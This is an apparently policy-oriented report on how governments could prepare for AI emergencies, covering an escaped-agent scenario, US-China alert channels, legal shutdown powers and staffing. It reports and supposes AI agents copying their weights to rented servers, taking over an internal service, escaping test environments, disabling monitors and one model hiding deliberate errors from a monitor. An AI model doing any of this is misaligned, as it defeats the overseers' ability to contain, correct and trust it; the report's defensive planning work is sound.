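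Participants in both series wanted independent technical expertise and a quicker way to work with other governments, although one scenario was about loss of control and the other about misuse. This supports the idea that a single plan can cover the early stages of both. However, both scenarios were cyberattacks, which may explain much of the similarity. Neither series included a pathogen. Governments have much older exercises for pathogens, such as Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack held in the United States in June 2001.

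### An outbreak and an escaped agent

Two hypothetical emergencies show where the responses would differ. Both timelines start at the first alert, although the danger began earlier. Infected people may travel for days before they feel ill, and a developer may not notice for weeks that an AI system has escaped.

In the outbreak, three patients arrive at a hospital with a severe infection that routine tests cannot identify. A man made the pathogen with a chatbot's help, but nobody knows this yet. During the first hour, doctors isolate the patients, protect the staff and phone the public health agency, as they would if the disease were natural.

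On the first day, a laboratory sequences the pathogen's genome and compares it with known ones. Health officials describe the illness to other hospitals, and interviewers ask the patients where they have been. If the genome looks engineered, police and intelligence agencies join the investigation. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging an event to be a possible international emergency.

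By the end of the week, health workers are tracing contacts, hospitals are clearing beds, and the government is distributing stockpiled protective equipment. Scientists are testing existing drugs and have begun work on a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, so until then the response has to rely mostly on isolation and protective equipment.

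The AI side of the response may begin only when police find the man's computer. The developer of the chatbot he used then preserves his account records, closes the gap in its safeguards and warns other developers, while the national AI safety institute checks whether other models have the same flaw. These steps could stop another attacker. Doctors might also learn from the records what he was trying to make.

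In the other emergency, a developer discovers that an agent has copied its own weights to rented servers abroad and is running there. Within the first hour, the developer stops every other copy of the model, cancels any passwords the agent might have taken, and saves its logs where the agent cannot alter them. The developer also phones the company that owns the servers.

The two companies then have to choose between cutting off the copy at once and watching it briefly to find other copies. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backup elsewhere. If the copy is probably still in that window, the companies should cut it off immediately.

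During the first day, the cloud provider suspends the account and keeps a copy of the disks. The national cyber agency circulates a description of the account's files and payment details, and other providers search for matches. The safety institute's specialists study the original model to predict what the copy will try next. Everyone uses phones or a separate messaging system, since the agent may be reading the developer's email. The foreign ministry contacts the country where the servers are.

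If there is only one copy of the AI, the emergency may be nearly over within a day or two. If there are copies in several countries, ministers spend the week deciding whether to restrict networks, while engineers look for dormant copies and rebuild affected machines. Restricting networks could prevent hospitals from opening patient records or ordering medicine, so health officials would also have to join the response.

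| | Outbreak | Escaped agent | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Doctors isolate patients and call public health officials | The developer stops other copies and calls the cloud provider | A duty officer who can reach ministers at any hour |
| First day | Laboratories identify the pathogen and hospitals look for cases | Cloud providers look for copies and the cyber agency circulates technical details | The crisis committee, police, intelligence agencies and a public information team |
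| First week | Contact tracing, protective equipment, drugs and work on a vaccine | Network restrictions, a search for dormant copies and rebuilt machines | The developer's logs, the safety institute's specialists and contacts abroad |
| Test for ending it | No new cases for a set period | No accepted test | A named official who makes the decision |

The staff shared by both responses are needed at different times. The safety institute's specialists are central to the escape from the start, but in the outbreak they may have nothing to do for several days. The other staff are hard to move between the two emergencies. An epidemiologist, for example, cannot search a data centre for stolen weights. The outbreak response can draw on existing institutions that have practised, while the response to an escape depends much more on whether a few private companies respond when the government contacts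 them. A government that uses the same early steps for both emergencies still has to decide how to divide its money between the two groups of specialists.

The second emergency would also be harder to end. Disease has an incubation period, so a long enough gap without new cases is good evidence that transmission has stopped, but a dormant copy of an AI system could outlast any waiting period officials chose. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnosis until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Officials could then lift restrictions in stages, starting with those that do the most harm to the public, and watch for signs of the agent after each stage.

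### Warning other countries

Foreign governments need to hear quickly about both a disease outbreak and an AI emergency, but only outbreaks have an established international alert system. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that the threshold for an alert must be low enough for other countries to help contain the danger. On the warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed, the top level means control has already broken down. An alert at that level would come too late.

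On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the announcement followed talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and came four days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. China's state news agency said only that the talks had covered AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the proposal. Keeping the two separate probably helped, because a warning system would be fragile if either side could suspend it over a trade dispute.

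Trump and Xi agreed that month to create an AI dialogue and an incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would require an alert, or what should happen after one. They also had not announced a date for the next talks, which were due in November. Of the six parts of a plan, the two countries have agreed to a communication line and published none of the others.

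The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The players in RAND's exercise faced this problem, and in all four sessions they wanted a back channel to China. If one government had called the other to say that the agent was its own, that it had not sent it, and how to recognize it, the players could have found it easier to choose between preparing for war and asking for help.

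China would have reason to doubt such a call, since an attacker could also claim that its AI had escaped. Mistrust is the main obstacle described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), although the experts cited there see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. A warning would be more credible if it included technical details that the other side could check, such as the addresses of the servers involved. But a government might hesitate to send those details because they could also reveal how a company's systems work.

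Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments should draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so countries could move fairly quickly once they had the political will. For AI, a draft would need a fixed core of obligations, optional parts for different kinds of crisis, and existing institutions to enforce it.

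One weakness of the comparison is that countries had years to agree on hydrofluorocarbons but might have only days to sign an agreement on an escaped agent. A draft that still needed signatures would be of little use in the first week, though it could shape the rules that countries adopt afterwards. Chatham House accepts that consensus among many states is too slow for the emergency itself and recommends using diplomatic back channels then. It also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, based in the international network of AI safety institutes. These teams could start sooner because the institutes already test models together.

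Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that he plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

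The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could extend their bilateral channel to other countries that host large data centres. A duty officer who has just found a foreign agent on a local server would need a list of contacts in each country, a short description of the events that require a call, and a deadline in hours, rather than just a general promise to report incidents.

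## Legal power to stop a dangerous system

A duty officer who finds an escaped AI agent in a local data centre can ask the operator to stop it. If the operator refuses or delays, the officer needs a shutdown power, which is legal authority for a government to order someone to switch off an AI system or the data centre running it. Britain, the EU and the United States each have only parts of that authority.

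A government might want to give four kinds of order. It could demand information, such as test results or an agent's logs. It could restrict public access to a model by delaying its release, withdrawing it or blocking some users. It could halt training or internal use, which would stop a company from working with a model it hasn't yet released. It could also order a data centre to shut down, which would stop everything else running there.

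The more disruptive an order is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Reasonable suspicion ought to be enough to obtain a company's logs, because handing them over disrupts little. Cutting the power to a building that also processes card payments should require much stronger evidence. Most evidence about a dangerous model is inside the company that built it, so a government that cannot demand information will struggle to justify the more disruptive orders.

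### Britain

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wanted a future AI bill to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions in an acute incident and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The power to direct companies could include telling one to stop training. Britain has not passed such a bill.

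Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and must have begun or be about to begin. Ministers must also show that the measure is urgent and that ordinary law is not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days.

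An engineered outbreak would easily meet those conditions. They would be much harder to meet for an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and done nothing else, because a minister would have to argue that the emergency was about to begin. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials have had little practice with them.

A group of MPs has proposed a shutdown power specific to AI in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the amendment with the backing of Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would let the technology secretary or another Secretary of State order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

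Because the trigger is a risk, the minister would not have to wait for a death before acting. The threshold is still high, and OpenAI's alert of 27 June about agents passing messages would not have met it.

Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order and hold regular emergency exercises. This may be the most useful part of the amendment, since staff who have never isolated one customer's machines from the rest may be unable to carry out a minister's order. After a shutdown, the operator would have to fix the problem and start monitoring for incidents before resuming.

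The government would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, which would allow time for a challenge in the High Court. This suits a dispute about a model whose risks build up over weeks, but it works poorly for an escaped agent, which may be reading the operator's email and would have time to move.

Eleven MPs from both main parties supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly reported on it. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 already brought large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give directions when a security breach threatens the nation. That power might cover an agent that breaks into a data centre, but it might not cover one that rents space there with a stolen credit card. Ministers have said they will consider strengthening the bill against loss of control, but they have not promised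 a shutdown power.

### The European Union

The European Commission has the clearest enacted power to take a model off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A panel of independent scientists can prompt the process by alerting the AI Office. The Commission may then open a structured dialogue with the company, and can end the matter by making the company's promises binding. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

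This careful procedure suits problems that develop slowly. The Act sets no emergency timetable, and nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still only planning a formal investigation.

The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. It can cut off European customers' access to a model, but the developer can keep running the model on its own computers in California. Because the Act exempts research and testing, the Commission would also have a weak case for stopping a training run.

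### California

California's current law, SB 53, relies on reports and fines and gives no official the authority to stop a model. SB 1047, which the legislature passed the year before SB 53, came closer. It would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model, according to the text on LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

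SB 1047 would have required companies to build in a way to shut down their AI systems, but it would not have given a state official the power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived the idea in September 2026, after the rogue AI incidents, by ordering state agencies to draft new rules.

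The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further than the bill the Governor of California vetoed. His summary proposes letting the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and the protocols would have to be verified. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July is a good reason to require verification.

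Independent testers would examine models during training as well as before release. That could give the state evidence early enough to act on a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap would apply before anything has gone wrong. Lawmakers would have to decide what to measure. They could, for example, limit the computing power that AI agents use for research, or require human approval at particular steps. Requiring approval would achieve little if an engineer could give it without reviewing the work.

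None of this is law yet. The legislature still has to settle which official signs a shutdown order, what evidence that official needs, and how quickly a judge reviews the order. Those details will determine whether the government can use the power on the first day of an emergency.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, so a state order to one of them could cut off users in all 50 states. That makes a conflict with the federal government more likely. Newsroom America reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Trump had earlier signed an order to curtail state AI laws.

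### Washington

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal official stop a dangerous AI model, so the government would have to rely on laws written for other purposes, each of which covers part of the problem.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It has even made companies delete algorithms. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition software it had built with customers' pictures. These cases take months or years and concern harm to consumers.

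Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. They are a natural basis for keeping a model from foreign users, but would do little to stop an American company from running the model in its own offices.

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the US president the closest thing to an off switch. If he proclaims a war or the threat of one, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication". It is unclear whether a court would count a data centre as such a facility, or an escaped AI agent as a threat of war. A president who acted without any statute would face a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

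The government has already issued a directive restricting access to models, in June 2026, to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Hendrix (2026) cites the episode in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system.

The same month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system for models. Four months after the order, the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question mattered to Britain, whose institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September.

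The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority and no budget, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. To stop a model, one of them would have to use the powers of his own agency, or the president would have to act.

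Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has started to use his powers by opening an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The investigation may produce information, but it can't replace a power to stop an agent the same day.

The White House also has a one-page safety accord with the industry that sets no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. They run the world's largest cloud businesses, so their cooperation would matter most if an agent had moved to rented servers.

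### Amodei's proposal for Congress

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a power that could be used against his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

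The testing element contains the strongest power. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily and in secret.

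That goes well beyond what his company proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for the government to be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against overly broad power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens the June scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and contrasts it with OpenAI's plan from eight days earlier, in which an evaluator could not block anything. The June scheme would protect the public from the release of a dangerous model, and the November version would also cover a model that is dangerous while still inside the company.

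In September, Amodei suggested two ways to control the overall pace of AI development. The government could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, because a company can keep going if it makes its model safer. Parekh concludes the result would be close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run without showing that harm was imminent.

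But thresholds depend on accurate tests. Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. An agency that relied on such tests could allow a model that had already exceeded the threshold.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. It depends less on testing, because no official would need to prove that the model was dangerous. It would also give outside testers time to finish, which AISI did not have with Astra. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably using it to build the next one. The government would need access to the company's logs or an evaluator in the building.

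Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. A law that bound every American developer would weaken that excuse, though it would not bind foreign competitors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

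Independent tests and resident evaluators would burden small developers more than large ones, so it is fair to ask whether a leading company wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. But capability thresholds and waiting periods apply first to the most advanced models, including Anthropic's.

The proposal is unlikely to become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but according to Parekh they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.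 Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, so California may act first.

| | Demand information | Restrict access | Halt training or internal use | Switch off a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No power specific to AI | Only under emergency regulations | Only under emergency regulations | Emergency regulations, or the proposed amendment |
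| EU | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, under the AI Act | Doubtful before a model reaches the market | Not under the AI Act |
| California | Reports and summaries under SB 53 | Recommended | Recommended, with a cap on self-improvement | Recommended orders apply to models |
| US federal government | Through agencies such as the trade commission | Used in June 2026 for foreign users | No clear power | Possibly in war or under threat of war |
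| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among the five elements |

### Which power suits which danger

Restricting access is the most effective response to misuse. If people find a way to make a chatbot help with pathogens, the urgent task is to keep attackers from using the model until its developer fixes the flaw. An official could order the company to withdraw the model, return to an earlier version or block all questions on the subject. Halting the company's next training run would not help, because attackers are using a model that already exists.

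For loss of control, the order of importance is nearly reversed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, partly on unreleased models. Somebody had to stop the test itself, because withdrawing OpenAI's products from customers would not have stopped the agents.

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They had the authority to stop the tests, but resumed them two days later. An official with the power to halt internal use could have prevented the restart if the company had been obliged to report the takeover. But nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed, so a power that depends on death, injury or damage to infrastructure could not have been used until after the attack, and perhaps not even then.

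A better trigger for this kind of order would be a breach of containment that the developer cannot show it has repaired. Officials can check for this in logs without predicting a catastrophe, and the developer can end the order by producing evidence of the repair. This trigger would have covered the events of 5 July. It would miss a dangerous model that has so far stayed within its limits, so the government would also need capability thresholds like Amodei's.

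Governments that set priorities by a threshold of 50 deaths could reasonably start with the power over public access, where the evidence is better and Europe already has a law that could serve as a template. A government mainly worried about extinction has more need of the power over training and internal use, because it cannot wait to learn from the first failure. It would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

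### Objections

A president or minister could use a shutdown power to punish a company that displeases him, or threaten to use it to win an unrelated concession. This fear is plausible because governments have often cut off the internet during protests and elections. The best reply is that the US government has already restricted access to models without a specific law. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that the president's order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) found that many details of the process were still confidential in August.

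A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, an expiry date and a report to the legislature. These requirements would probably restrain a government that now acts without them. They would not remove the danger of abuse, because courts tend to defer to governments that cite national security, and the evidence would often be secret.

Companies can also object that an order would take effect before they had a chance to answer it. Other laws deal with this by holding the hearing just after the order. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize poultry it believed to be rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue later. The US Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing dangerous food, but must offer the company a hearing within two days.

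The same timing would work for an AI system, with the order lapsing unless a judge extends it. Training runs can restart from a saved version, so losing two days is tolerable. Judges would need technical advisers who work for neither side. Deciding what they should accept as proof is harder when the government fears an event that has never happened, and existing law offers little guidance.

False alarms are certain if governments act on early signs. Their cost matters as much as their number. An order is worth giving when

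p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss the order would prevent, and C is what the order costs. Take some made-up figures. If a real case would do $10 billion of damage and a two-day halt to training costs $20 million, the halt is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2%, even though more than 99 such alarms in 100 might be false. Switching off a data centre for $500 million would need a probability above 5%.

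This is a good answer for short, cheap halts, but it fails when the feared loss is extinction. With the Apollo group's estimate of $550 trillion for L, the same formula would justify switching off the data centre at a probability of less than one in a million, which almost any anxious official could claim. As well as weighing expected losses, a law should require that someone has observed a specific event, such as an agent disabling its monitor. Even then, nobody knows how many false alarms companies and the public would tolerate before officials became reluctant to act on a real one.

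Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model that a government wants to stop. Officials can often reduce the disruption with a narrower order that disables one capability, blocks new customers or makes the developer switch users to an older model. Essential services could also keep a second supplier, as many already do for electricity.

The objection hardly applies to unreleased models, since no hospital relies on them. The power that governments most lack is therefore one of the least disruptive to the public. The objection has more force for data centres, which hold the systems of many unrelated customers. An operator that can isolate a single customer would avoid most of the harm, which is another reason for drills. It is still unclear which essential services depend on which models. The European officials in RAND's exercises had no such list, and without one a minister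 would have to guess C.

A government's orders also apply only within its borders. A British minister can have a server shut down in Slough but not in Texas, where an American company may be training a model she considers dangerous. If the company does business in Britain, she can threaten that business, but a developer trying to stay ahead of its competitors might simply leave. Her best option is to persuade the American government to act. Other countries also depend on Washington to keep their access to American models. The directive of June 2026 showed that an American order can take a model away from foreign hospitals and banks without their governments having any say.

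Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers extinction from AI a serious prospect, propose a much larger remedy. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. The plan relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust one another. Such an agreement would answer the objection, but it does not exist. The two governments have so far agreed on an incident channel whose thresholds they have not published, so for now no foreign official has the legal power to stop a dangerous training run in an unwilling country.

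Finally, an order works only if someone receives it and can carry it out. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A thief will not obey an order to delete stolen weights, and an agent hidden on home computers has no operator to receive one. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies under the developer's control.

Most dangerous models spend their first months on a few companies' computers, where an order can still stop them. Open models lag behind closed ones by roughly half a year, so an order restricting a closed model could allow about that much time to strengthen defences against misuse. If an AI system is trying to escape, legal powers are useful only until it makes its first hidden copy.

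## Dividing staff and money between the two aims

A government with few AI specialists has to decide how many should work on mass-casualty events and how many on loss of control. It needs to hire them before an emergency, because when an AI agent is about to copy itself, there is little time to find someone who can read its logs and brief a minister. AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

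### Who works on this now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its technical team the largest of its kind in any government. Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, puts the whole organization at about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives roughly 100 employees, probably counting only the technical staff. The annual report from DSIT (2026), the technology department that AISI belongs to, also counts more than 100 technical staff and says they have tested more than 30 models.

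DSIT's spending plan (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that would raise the yearly budget by half.

CAISI, the American centre since renamed CAISSI, will receive about $10 million this year. AISI receives £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which is roughly eight times as much. The Star compares the $10 million with £360 million for AISI, but DSIT's yearly figures show that the £360 million must cover several years. At AISI's level of funding per employee, $10 million would support about 25 people, though the American centre can probably borrow scientists from the rest of NIST.

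Public staffing figures for the other bodies are less complete. In 2025 the European Commission said the whole EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, and its safety unit is one of several units. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Australia's new institute will run on a fraction of the funding of similar bodies abroad, though the minister in charge told senators it could still address the risks.

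California's Office of Emergency Services has hired one contributor to Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report on SB 53. Another contributor has since joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI, which shows that the office must compete with AI companies for staff.

### Why the specialists are hard to hire

Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Misuse Red Team* job advert, which closed in September 2026. At the top level, nearly half of the pay is a technical allowance added to the base salary. A senior researcher can therefore earn more than £100,000, the bottom of the director's pay range. AI companies still pay far more. Many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay.

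The companies also hire faster. Candidates in this field normally go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but in 2024 AISI persuaded the commission to waive this requirement for a limited number of specialists, provided they passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission has since extended the arrangement to other organizations.

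Security vetting is harder to speed up. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can start testing models almost immediately but may have to wait years to read the most secret intelligence about who is misusing them.

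In late November 2026 the same page listed no technical vacancies. AISI may still need more specialists, since the new money was only a month old and posts may not have opened yet.

### What each aim requires

| Aim | Staff | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing mass-casualty events | Biologists and chemists | Judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory |
| | Public-health planners | Prepare hospitals, surveillance and stockpiles |
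| | Cyber defenders | Find and fix weaknesses in essential services |
| Preventing loss of control | Researchers on deception | Find out whether a model hides its abilities or intentions |
| | Researchers on autonomy | Measure what a model can do without human help, including copying itself |
| | Containment engineers | Build and attack the barriers that hold a model in |
| Both | Lawyers, intelligence analysts and crisis staff | Establish who may act, what is happening and whom to call |

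In practice, staff do not divide neatly between the two aims. AISI's misuse team tries to trick chatbots into explaining how to make weapons, but its job advert asks for experience of research on large language models and does not mention biology. People who can train such a model, make it fail and write up the result rigorously are the scarcest staff, and both aims need them.

Britain also has plenty of biologists outside AISI. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the defence laboratory, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will focus at first on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. No such network of older agencies exists for loss of control, so specialists in that field have to come mainly from universities, nonprofits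 and AI companies.

Governments can get around the salary problem by paying researchers where they already work. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world. Grants can fund research on deception, but a university team has no duty to answer the phone at night or send someone to a crisis meeting.

Most of the money Britain announced in October is for the mass-casualty aim. HM Treasury lists £165 million for biosecurity (£100 million of it for the new lab) and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. The extra £120 million for AISI will serve both aims. Even if AISI spent half of it on loss of control, that would be about a seventh of the £415 million total.

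This does not prove that the government thinks loss of control is a small problem, because disease surveillance needs laboratories and equipment, which cost more than office space, and it also helps against natural outbreaks. The new lab will also depend heavily on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, twice the public contribution, mostly in credits for using their models.

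### Planning for functions instead of threats

Governments usually plan for emergencies with a risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and argues that AI is too unpredictable for this method.

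Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, list what the government would need to be able to do in each, and invest first in the functions that help across many of them. The choice of scenarios still matters. The United States once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios. Because 12 of them involved terrorism, the list was biased towards it.

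To limit this bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios by a fixed rule. They took four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind they varied three yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. In the biological scenarios, for example, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether the person was authorized to use the AI capability, and whether only a few people had access to it. If several scenarios fitted a combination, they preferred the more severe one.

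They defined a capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power, and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The raters then scored its effectiveness and harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

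A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where

A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

where A is 1 if the capability is needed, E is its effectiveness and X is the harm it does. In other words, it must be at least partly effective without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis (E = 3), and another counts only those with no substitute in scenarios that threaten human existence.

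The pilot's results favour coordination, which is useful in almost every crisis but seldom ends one. Mobilizing government institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems qualified in 32%.

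The study also measured the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a competent government could improvise:

| Kind of crisis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had 11 of the 12 could still fail. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities. Only the existential scenarios required four of the capabilities, all of which were forms of containment.

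These numbers come from a very small trial. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used no panel of outside experts. Raters also assumed that any earlier capability a measure depends on was missing, which may have made improvising look harder. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. The order of the gaps is still believable, because public health and cyber defence agencies have existed for decades, while no government has an agency for escaped AI.

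The method also ranks capabilities without showing how to divide money between them, such as whether the next £10 million should go to vaccines or to containment. Leaving the scenarios unweighted in effect treats them as equally likely, so a type of crisis counts for more if the library contains more scenarios of it.

The paper does recommend two cheap steps. A government should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check that it already has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. This advice is timely in Britain, where DSIT's annual report lists among its principal risks that a lack of tested plans could delay the department's response to a major incident. DSIT carried that risk over from the year before.

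### How countries score

The World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries is one of the few attempts to compare national readiness. Its indicators cover six dimensions, including verification and accountability. A country scores well if it has arrangements that outsiders can verify, such as a law, a standard or a reporting scheme.

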